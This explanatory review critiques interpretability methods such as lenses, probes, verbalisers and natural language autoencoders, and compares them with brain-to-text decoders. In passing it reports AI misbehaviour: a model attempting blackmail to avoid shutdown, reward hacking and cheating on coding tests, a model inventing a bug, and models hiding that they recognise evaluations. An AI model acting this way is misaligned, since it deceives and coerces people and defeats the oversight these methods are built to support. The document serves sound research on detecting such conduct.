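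Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a language model believes or intends, and should be grounded in demanding tests of behaviour. The Qwen3 experiment supports combining the two kinds of evidence, but it also shows that a behavioural test can reveal little when it records only the final answer.

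### Lesions in a microprocessor

Even a precise intervention with a large, repeatable effect can lead to the wrong explanation. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience methods to the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

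Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were essential for one game but not for the other two. These transistors perform simple operations, such as helping to add binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation. The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly suggest that the chip contains transistors for Donkey Kong.

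The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depended on. But the experiment tested only three games, so it would be a mistake to name a transistor's function after the only game that its loss disrupted. A researcher who removes a direction from a language model and sees worse results on one of three benchmarks could make the same mistake by naming the direction after that benchmark. If the experiment had tested a hundred programs, many of the "Donkey Kong" transistors would probably have mattered to other programs too, and what those programs had in common might have helped identify the operation that the transistors carried out.

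## What can be inferred from the words that a lens displays?

A probe tests for something the researcher chose in advance, such as whether a statement is true, whereas a lens returns a ranked list of words that the researcher interprets afterwards. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored these results, but a lens displayed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt" and "fraud". These words suggest that the model had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it with planted text. The strength of this evidence depends on how the lens produces its words and how often it displays the same words in other circumstances.

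### Three lenses

The logit lens applies the model's own final scoring step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here norm rescales the activation, W is the matrix that gives each token its score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The method assumes that the earlier layer encodes concepts along the same directions as the last layer. This is roughly true near the end of the network but often false earlier.

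The tuned lens tries to correct for the difference with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts A and b to make the result match the model's final next-token scores as closely as possible. Interpreting an activation with the tuned lens therefore assumes that the model's final next-token prediction is a good guide to what the activation contains.

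Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix comes from measuring the effect of the later layers:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)), where J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, that lists how much each number in the final activation at position t′ would change if a number in h at position t changed slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, over positions t, and over t′ from t onward. The lens therefore assumes that the average effect of a small change is a good guide to what a whole activation does in a particular prompt. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

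Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the last layer uses the first as the score for "Mars" and the second as the score for "bread". An early layer stores the concept of Mars in the second number, and later layers move it to the first. For the early activation (0, 1), the logit lens displays "bread". The Jacobian lens accounts for the move by converting the activation to (1, 0), so it displays "Mars". With a larger vocabulary, a tuned lens might display "red" if prompts that lead the model to represent Mars usually end with that answer.

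Something similar happened with a real prompt where the model had to identify Mars and then name its colour. The Jacobian lens displayed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens displayed fragments such as "valea" in the first 58% of the network, then "Mars" and "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens displayed "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did, but almost all of this advantage came from b, which is the same for every input. A word it displays in these layers may therefore reflect words that the model commonly outputs rather than anything in the prompt. The other two lenses are also unreliable there. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether their lens fails to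 read such content.

They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The Jacobian lens revealed that step most reliably in all six, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens in two.

All three lenses can display only single tokens. "Blackmail" and "photosynthesis" each take more than one, so the Jacobian lens displayed "black" and "phot". To display whole words, the researchers built a variant called the template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 words, computed from activations recorded just before the model would naturally say the word. The template lens displayed "blackmail" in full, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also gave a few words high scores in many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so the researchers filtered those words out.

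Even when every concept has its own token, the lens outputs only a list. The words "spider", "legs" and "eight" do not show whether or how the model relates the three concepts.

### How much one word can prove

Concluding that a model considers a text fabricated because a lens displays "fake" is a reverse inference. Poldrack analysed this kind of inference in brain imaging with Bayes' rule in 2006, and the same rule applies to a lens. If S is the state and w is the displayed word,

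P(S | w) = P(w | S) P(S) / [P(w | S) P(S) + P(w | not S) P(not S)]

The comparison on six sets of prompts roughly estimated P(w | S), the chance that the lens displays the right word when the model is using the concept. How strongly the word supports the inference that the model is using the concept depends just as much on P(w | not S), the chance that the lens displays the word when the model is not using it.

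In an invented example, a company checks 1,000 conversations, and in 20 of them the model considers something in the prompt fabricated. The lens displays "fake" in 80% of those 20 conversations and in 5% of the other 980. That makes 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of the alarms are correct. If the lens still displayed "fake" in 80% of the 20 conversations but in just 0.5% of the others, there would be about 5 false alarms, and about 77% of all alarms would be correct.

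The false-alarm rate must also cover all the lists that the researcher searched. If "fake" appeared by chance in one list in 10,000, and each prompt yielded 3,400 independent lists, it would appear at least once in 29% of prompts. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring lists resemble each other, but it could still be far above the rate for a single list.

Gurnee and colleagues give a realistic example of how rare a state can be. They examined about 94,000 positions in transcripts of safety tests on Claude Opus 4.6. A verbaliser, together with a language model that graded its descriptions, had flagged 198 of these as showing that Claude recognised a test without saying so. The researchers scored positions by how strongly the Jacobian lens displayed "fictional" and "simulation", compared with 100 unrelated words. This score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC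 of 0.853.

Only 0.2% of positions are flagged. If the scores of flagged and unflagged positions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 86 of the 198 flagged positions, along with about 4,700 others. Fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct, and "correct" here means only that the lens agrees with the verbaliser, which may be wrong. Such a score could help to rank transcripts for human review, but it would be poor evidence about any one of them.

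### Other reasons for the same word

A displayed word is more informative than a random one. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens displayed "orange" partway through. When the prompt neither named the target concept nor asked the model to think about it, the target almost never reached the top of the list.

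However, mentioning the concept made it appear in the lens nearly as often as asking the model to concentrate on it did. Telling the model not to think about the concept made it appear about as often as a mention did. The concept appeared much less often than after a mention when the prompt described it as irrelevant to the task. So if a conversation includes the word "fake", seeing "fake" in a lens is weak evidence that the model has judged anything to be fake.

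A word can also appear because it is related to something in the text. When a model had read just the first word of a list, "shark", the lens displayed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". For lists of 80 words from one category, the lens displayed nearly all 80 after the model had read only the first few. The researchers take this to mean that the model represents the category through the words that belong to it. Similarly, "fake" might indicate a general topic such as fraud or fiction.

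In the paper's case studies, the lens displayed "fake" when a model read an artificial scenario, when a model read fabricated search results, and when a model that had failed to find a software bug decided to invent one. The researchers interpret the word as recognition that the material was fake in the first two cases and as a sign of deception in the third. Each interpretation is plausible given the surrounding text, but readers could not tell them apart from the word alone.

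Training can also cause a lens to display certain words. The researchers studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, comparing versions from different stages of training. On ordinary requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, the lens displayed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. These words almost never appeared in a version without the special training. But they were already common in a version that had been trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat. They became more common after reinforcement learning and less common after safety training. The words distinguish these versions, but they may partly reflect the subject of the documents rather than an intention to deceive the user.

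Another model had learned to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. The Jacobian lens displayed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt tested, even those unrelated to the biases. The logit lens displayed neither word. For a comparison model without the hidden aim, the Jacobian lens displayed neither word on any prompt. This comparison is a useful check on false alarms, but the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", so an investigator without that knowledge might have overlooked "reward" and "bias".

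The absence of a word proves even less than its presence, because a model can use information that a lens does not display. To end each line of a passage at the right width, a model must keep track of how many characters it has written. While a model did this, the lens displayed essentially no numbers, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the length of a line.

### Swapping the displayed concepts

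The earlier swap of "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concept, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the animal swap does not work only by swapping the answers, as it might if the "spider" direction contained a trace of "8" and the "ant" direction a trace of "6". In that case, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same layers.

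Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens directions matter more than other traces of the same concept. For each unspoken concept, they built a direction by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it into a sum of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part usually accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented the swap from indirectly changing the lens part.

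The result is good evidence that later layers use these directions in reasoning. The lens selects the "ant" direction for making the model output "ant", but the experiment counted how often the model output "6", so the selection method did not make an advantage inevitable.

Swaps did not always work. The researchers tried the same swap on different questions, for example replacing France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and got the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had displayed only weakly, especially numbers.

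A more dramatic intervention is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The lens displayed "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such tokens. The model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

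The removed directions clearly affected the model's behaviour. However, removing them should also make it harder for the model to write words such as "fake" in its reasoning, and what it writes early on influences what it does later. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of silent recognition from the effect of writing it down.

### A comparison with conscious access

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions behave like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They agree that the model can report the displayed concepts and use them flexibly, while routine processing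 continues without them.

They also point out several differences. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons, but the model uses the same units for everything. They estimate that human working memory holds three or four items, while about 25 lens directions are active at once in the model.

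Dehaene and Naccache suspect that those 25 directions include many facets of one idea. Later experiments supported this. When a model read lists of unrelated words, the lens displayed only about six of them at any point, with one or two in any single layer. So 25 words in a lens are not necessarily 25 separate thoughts.

The commentary also asked for evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. The Anthropic researchers then gave models an input halfway between two country names. Activations in early layers reflected the mixture in proportion, but from about 38% of the way through the network they were close to those for one country or the other. This strengthens the parallel with the brain, but what it implies about consciousness depends on the theory. For Dehaene and Naccache, becoming conscious of something means only that information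 about it enters the workspace. If consciousness requires a biological brain, as other theories hold, the same experiments would not be evidence of it.

### True answers behind false ones

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested lenses on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They contradicted each of 25 facts in five ways. One way was to ask a question that assumed the falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model accepted the falsehood in 18 of these 25 questions, but in only one to four of 25 when the prompt stated it openly and then asked for the truth.

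In 25 of the 29 errors, the Jacobian lens displayed the true word among its top ten somewhere in the later part of the network. The logit lens did so in 21 of those 25 and in none of the other four. This difference is too small to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

In the same layers, a linear probe detected 14 of the errors and raised false alarms on 5 of 20 control prompts that contained no falsehood. At its best layer, it detected 18 errors and raised 4 false alarms. Davide and Collovà give no false-alarm rate for either lens because a lens produces a ranking rather than a yes-or-no decision. But they had already turned the ranking into a decision by counting a word as present if it reached the top ten, and could have applied that rule to suitable controls.

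This gap matters for the conclusion that the model "knows" the truth. Chance would almost never put a particular word in the top ten of a 51,200-token vocabulary, but a question that mentions the capital of France could bring up "Paris" by association, whether or not the model had detected the mistake. A suitable control would be to count how often "Paris" appears when a question mentions the capital of France without making a false claim about it. The existing controls for the probe can't provide this number.

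The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the probe predicts whether a prompt contains a falsehood, while the lens has to display the correct answer. A model might represent that the prompt contains a falsehood without representing the correct answer, or the reverse.

The interventions offer stronger evidence. In the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had found the truth, Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the false word and let the model answer again. Two people who did not know which answers came from which intervention judged that the removal corrected 11 answers and made 3 worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. According to an automatic check, removing the direction for an unrelated word or for the true word also corrected none.

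So the correct answer was available to the model in at least some cases, but this does not fully establish that the model was suppressing it. With the false word blocked, the model had to say something else, and the correct name may just have been the next most likely choice.

The simpler logit lens worked about as well for this purpose. By the automatic check, removing its direction for the false word restored the truth in 12 cases, against 13 for the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues found larger effects for Jacobian directions in their models, so the advantage may depend on the model or the layers. Removing the probe's direction restored the truth in no cases, but there was little reason to expect that removing a direction for "this premise is false" would bring back a particular name.

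Davide and Collovà also removed the direction for the true word in 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and the word disappeared from 99 answers. One answer attributed the Mona Lisa to an artist "named Italian painter". Removing a lens direction can therefore stop a model from writing a word while leaving the rest of the sentence mostly intact. This effect complicates the blackmail experiment.

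### A model trained to hide that it recognises tests

To measure false alarms, researchers need to know when the state is absent, which is difficult if the model never reports it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The model produced the sign in fewer than 1% of answers when the system prompt said that it was not being evaluated.

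The researchers built their lenses and probes on the original model, so none of the methods could learn what the sign meant. They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The table shows AUROC at the position where the methods did best, just before the model began to reason. The first lens column uses the Anthropic readout, and the second uses a longer list of words about tests minus a list about ordinary use.

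| Prompts | Lens, Anthropic readout | Lens, longer lists | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The best lens readout had a slightly higher median than the best probe, but neither was reliable across all four sets. These figures are probably too high, because Donnelly and colleagues tried 22 lens readouts at 11 positions and chose the best combination using the same prompts they scored it on. On BBH, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The lens's AUROC of 0.777 is well below that, so it is no evidence that the lens readout reflected anything beyond the prompt's wording.

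The results leave open whether lenses can detect recognition of a test. The section sign mostly followed cues that a prompt was an exam question. Its correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and −0.09 with the model's remarks about being deliberately evaluated. Words such as "fictional" suit an invented blackmail scenario better than a multiple-choice question. A lens may also have displayed signs of recognition that were on neither list.

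### No labels to overfit, but many choices to make

A lens avoids some of the problems of a trained decoder. The logit lens has nothing to fit, and the Jacobian lens needs only unlabelled text. Neither is trained on labels for deception, so neither can learn that the deceptive prompts in a training set happen to be longer or ruder. The tuned lens also needs no human labels, but because it learns from the model's outputs, it can learn whatever usually accompanies them. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparisons, the Jacobian lens outperformed the other two with as few as ten passages.

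The same problems can return through the researcher's choices about which words count as evidence, at which layers and positions, and how high they must rank. In the Minerva study, the Jacobian lens displayed the true word for 5 errors if the word had to rank first, 20 if it had to be in the top five, and 25 if it had to be in the top ten. Extending the limit to 25 words added no more. For the model with the section sign, changing the word list raised the median AUROC from 0.531 to 0.717 at the same position.

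If researchers choose the words and cutoffs after looking at the results, the analysis is circular even though the lens used no labels. Showing only the most striking lists in a figure adds a second problem, selective display. Fixing the words and cutoffs beforehand prevents the circularity, but it doesn't remove confounds from the prompts. If every suspicious prompt in a test set contains the word "fraud" and no harmless one does, a lens that displays "fraud" will separate them perfectly, but so will a text search for the word.

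## When a generative model writes the readout, how much comes from the measurement?

A lens produces a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Other decoders use a language model to write whole sentences. These are easier to read, but a language model can write fluent sentences from almost any input, just as an image generator produced convincing pictures from shuffled brain data. A sentence's fluency is therefore no evidence that its content came from the brain or network under study.

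### How a language model can outweigh the recording

Most of these decoders combine two sources of information. The recording makes some sentences more likely than others, and so does the language model, which favours common phrases over odd ones. Bayes' rule describes the combination, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(sentence | recording) ∝ P(recording | sentence) × P(sentence)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the language model gives a sentence before anyone looks at the recording.

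Suppose a person in a scanner hears "she drank the ink", and the decoder considers only this sentence and "she drank the milk". The language model gives "milk" a probability of 99% and "ink" 1%. The recording points the right way, because it is five times as likely if the person heard "ink". The odds of "ink" against "milk" are then

(0.01 / 0.99) × 5 ≈ 0.05

so the decoder prints "she drank the milk". The recording would have to favour "ink" by more than 99 to 1 to change the output. If the person had heard "milk", the decoder would have been right even with the scanner switched off. To measure what the recording contributes, researchers have to compare the decoder with the same language model working without a usable recording.

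### Stories decoded from fMRI

In 2023 Tang and others built a decoder that works much like this example. Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model* describes how three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to podcasts and radio stories. For each person, the researchers trained an encoding model to predict the brain's response to a sequence of words. To decode a new story, the language model GPT-1 proposed likely continuations, the encoding model predicted the brain's response to each, and the decoder kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the scan. One fMRI image captures the response to as many as 20 words, so the scan alone cannot determine the exact wording.

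In one story, the narrator got up from an air mattress and pressed their face to a bedroom window, expecting to see eyes but finding only darkness. In the decoded version, the narrator walked up to a window, stood on their toes, looked out and saw nothing. The window and the empty view match the story, but the original narrator did not stand on their toes.

The decoded text matched the story's meaning better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points. Tang and others set the chance level by having the language model generate text without using the scans to choose the words, which is the right comparison here. The percentages are not the share of words the decoder got right.

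In another test, the decoder's output turned to gibberish when participants told themselves a different story while listening to the recorded one. The recording and the language model had not changed, so the difference must have come from brain activity.

### Sentences decoded from noise

Decoders that turn EEG into text have done much worse in such comparisons. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, examined a widely copied design in which one network processes EEG recorded during reading and passes the result to a pretrained language model, which writes the sentence. Earlier studies had tested this design with teacher forcing, which gives the language model the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. For "the cat sat on the mat", it predicts the last word after seeing "the cat sat on the", even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Teacher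 forcing is a standard way to train a language model, but nobody can supply the correct words when a patient uses the decoder.

Jo and colleagues trained and tested the system on EEG, then did the same with random numbers. They tried three language models, with and without teacher forcing. The table shows BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Language model | Teacher forcing | EEG | Random numbers |
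|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART | No | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | Yes | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Pegasus | No | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Teacher forcing roughly tripled the scores or more, and EEG gave almost no advantage over noise. A BART system trained on EEG also scored 39.3 when the researchers tested it on random numbers, so it was evidently not using its input. Only T5 without teacher forcing did slightly better with EEG, by about one point.

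The outputs show why fluency is misleading. One participant read that a film was neither particularly good nor monstrous, but without teacher forcing, the system trained on EEG wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The version trained on noise wrote about someone's education at the University of Virginia. The reading material included Wikipedia articles, and both systems had apparently learned how a typical biography begins.

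Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison on the same data with eight models and again could not distinguish EEG from noise. They then recorded people silently recalling the same sentences on several days. Here their models predicted a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the sentence's meaning, instead of generating text. For the BART-based model, the correlation between predicted and true embeddings was 0.15 with EEG and 0.06 with noise. The correlation was higher with EEG than with noise in all eight models.

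This is some evidence that EEG contains information about the sentences, but it has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues split training and test data by session, but the same sentences recur across sessions, so a model could succeed by recognising a sentence from training. The noise scores also match those from the old dataset to two decimal places for all eight models. Separate runs on different sentences would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so the new dataset may not have had its own noise baseline.

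### Captions for videos

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, tried to limit the language model's influence. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner, and linear decoders learned to predict features of each video's captions from brain activity. A language model had computed these features from captions that other people wrote. To describe a new video, the method starts with a meaningless placeholder and repeats three steps 100 times:

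1. Hide some words in the current candidate descriptions, or insert gaps.
2. Have a second language model fill the gaps with words that suit the context.
3. Keep the candidates whose features best match those decoded from the brain.

Horikawa then used each description to pick the right video out of 100, with about 50% accuracy. This test is much more informative than checking whether the captions are readable, because a language model with no access to the brain would write equally fluent captions but pick the right video at the chance rate of 1%.

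It is harder to tell whether the brain data also determined how the words fit together. A decoder might find "dog", "ball" and "chase" in the brain data, while the language model supplies the relation that the dog chases the ball. Horikawa shuffled the words of the finished descriptions and found that the shuffled versions matched the brain-decoded features less well. But this comparison is a form of circular analysis, because the method had selected each description for its match to those features. Shuffling would probably have worsened the match even if the features were noise.

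Another control avoids that problem. When Horikawa trained the decoders on captions with shuffled words, the method produced incoherent strings that still contained relevant words. So the gap-filling model does not turn every output into a proper sentence. The structure of the coherent outputs could still come from typical scenes in the training captions, which Horikawa accepts the study cannot rule out. A better test would use videos of unusual events, such as a man biting a dog.

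### Typed sentences

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, a study led by researchers at Meta, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 35 people as they typed Spanish sentences they had just memorised. They used EEG or magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Their decoder, Brain2Qwerty, has three stages, and the paper shows what each adds. One participant made two mistakes while typing "el beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks).

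| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Typed by the participant | EL BEMEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESFOS |
| First network, reading short stretches of MEG | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII |
| Second network, adding sentence context | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO |
| Language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |

The final text is perfect, and more accurate than the participant's typing. In another case, the participant typed "EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS" and the system still produced the correct sentence. This correction is useful in a communication aid, but it means the output is not a faithful record of what the fingers did.

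The earlier stages show that much of the text did come from the brain. For correctly typed characters, the error rate was 52% with the first network alone and 38% with the second added. The complete system averaged 32% over all characters. Before the language model made any corrections, the decoder tended to confuse keys that are close together on the keyboard, which is an error to expect from decoding hand movements but not from a language model. The second network may also have learned some regularities of Spanish from the training sentences, so the 38% may not come from the recording alone.

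With EEG the error rate was 67%, and the system turned "la presencia de los tipos" into "la declarada de los celos". The words are real Spanish, but both content words are wrong. For the version published in *Nature Neuroscience*, The Decoder reports average error rates of 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG.

*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, which uses a fine-tuned large language model. Nine people typed for ten hours each, and the system got 39% of words wrong on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 29%, since one wrong character makes a whole word wrong. A more powerful language model can also repair more errors, so the results before its corrections matter even more.

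### Why implants work despite the same design

Speech implants depend on language models too. In 2021 Moses and others reported on a man who had lost his speech after a stroke. Electrodes on the surface of his brain recorded his attempts to say sentences from a 50-word vocabulary. The median word error rate was 60.5% without a language model and 25.6% with one. The same year, Willett and others decoded attempted handwriting from electrodes in a paralysed man's motor cortex. Lévy and colleagues give that study's character error rate as below 6%, and below 1% after a language model corrected the text.

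The language model removed more than half of the errors in both cases. This is acceptable in a communication device, because the user needs the right words rather than a pure readout of motor cortex. The researchers knew which sentence the person was trying to produce, so they could count the errors, and the user can see the output and reject it. Neither check is available when a decoder describes a thought that nobody has reported.

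The prior does make it harder for users to say something unusual. A person who means "she drank the ink" may have to override the language model's predictions, and the same goes for rare names.

Brain2Qwerty learns from people who are typing, but its intended users cannot type, as The Next Web (2026) points out. An implant described in Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) avoids this practical problem by decoding attempted keystrokes.

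### Verbalisers and the text in the prompt

Verbalisers similarly combine evidence from the activation with their own knowledge, which acts as the prior. Activations also contain a great deal of information about the prompt, so a verbaliser might describe the prompt and add facts of its own without revealing anything about how the target model (the one under study) processes the prompt.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility. In a typical benchmark question, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. If it answers "dollar", the target may have retrieved that fact, or the verbaliser may have detected "United States" and supplied "dollar" itself.

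Li and colleagues tested two verbalisers. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model while it processes another prompt, and needs no training when the two models are the same. LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave an untrained copy of the model the original text and the question, with no activations. On six sets of questions, average accuracy with Llama was 64% for LIT, 38% for Patchscopes and 64% for the text alone. With Ministral, the figures were 61%, 27% and 68%. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has extracted anything beyond the text.

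The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. An ordinary language model given only this reconstruction answered about as well as LIT on most of the question sets. So the activations contained enough of the prompt for a verbaliser to answer by reconstructing it, although the experiment doesn't prove that LIT did.

### Facts that only one model has learned

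For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people, gave them attributes such as a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. The prompts named a person without giving the attribute, so the answer had to come from one of the models. When even the countries and foods were fictional, the target had learned the facts, but both verbalisers, which had not learned them, scored 0% on every attribute.

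The researchers then trained the verbaliser on similar facts. Average accuracy rose to 24% for LIT and 35% for Patchscopes when the target had also learned those facts, and to 27% and 37% when it had not. The verbalisers' descriptions of the target's knowledge were evidently drawn from their own.

The scores need careful interpretation. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would give at least 10%, and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. A linear probe on the activations of the target that had learned the facts averaged only 25%, so those activations may not have contained the attributes in an easily readable form. That could explain some of the verbalisers' failures, but not how they got facts from a target that had not learned them.

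### Rebuilding an activation from its description

LIT needs questions with known answers for training, and nobody has such answers for a model's unspoken thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the answers with a reconstruction test. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) pairs a verbaliser with a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. Each training step works like this:

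1. Record an activation h while the target model reads a passage.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt in place of a word, and have it write a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description, and have it produce an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the error ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

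The researchers report the share of variance explained, the equivalent of R² for whole activations:

share = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation.

Both parts start as copies of the target model, but training from there was unstable, and some early runs ended in garbled text. The researchers therefore first gave Claude passages of text, asked it what a language model reading them must be "thinking about", and trained both parts on its answers. The share was 0.3 to 0.4 after this warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

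The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and they could also succeed by describing only the passage. The reconstructor is made from the target's own early and middle layers, so given a good paraphrase of the passage, it may compute a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quote the passage, though they are too short to copy all of it.

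### How often the descriptions are false

Claims about the passage are the easiest to check. For Claude Opus 4.6, the passage supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims naming a person or thing, and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually related to the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention.

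On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. But these tests cover only claims about the text. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" in the same way, and there is no reason to assume such claims are more reliable.

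Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much the warm start matters, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. In another version, they told Claude to make only false statements. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for one with a normal warm start, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. In the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% by the end of training.

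False statements can support a good reconstruction if they are false in a consistent way. If a verbaliser always describes football as rugby, the reconstructor can learn to convert "rugby" back into the activation for football. A few true details may also account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about that word still explained 67% of the variance.

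These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's comparable run. The Opus 4.6 version made true claims far more often, even though it explained less of the variance (61%). Qwen's low rate of true claims may therefore not apply to larger models, but the reconstruction score clearly doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

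Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. When they added the difference between the two activations to the model's own, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the poems were odd.

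The result shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that influence the model, but it is weaker evidence that the original description was right. The edit adds a "mouse" direction, which might produce a mouse even if the model had never planned a rabbit. Changing an unrelated word to "mouse" would be a useful control.

Another edit avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adding the resulting direction made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did. The edit did not name the answer, so it probably acted on something earlier in the model's processing. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not appear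 in Anthropic's public service.

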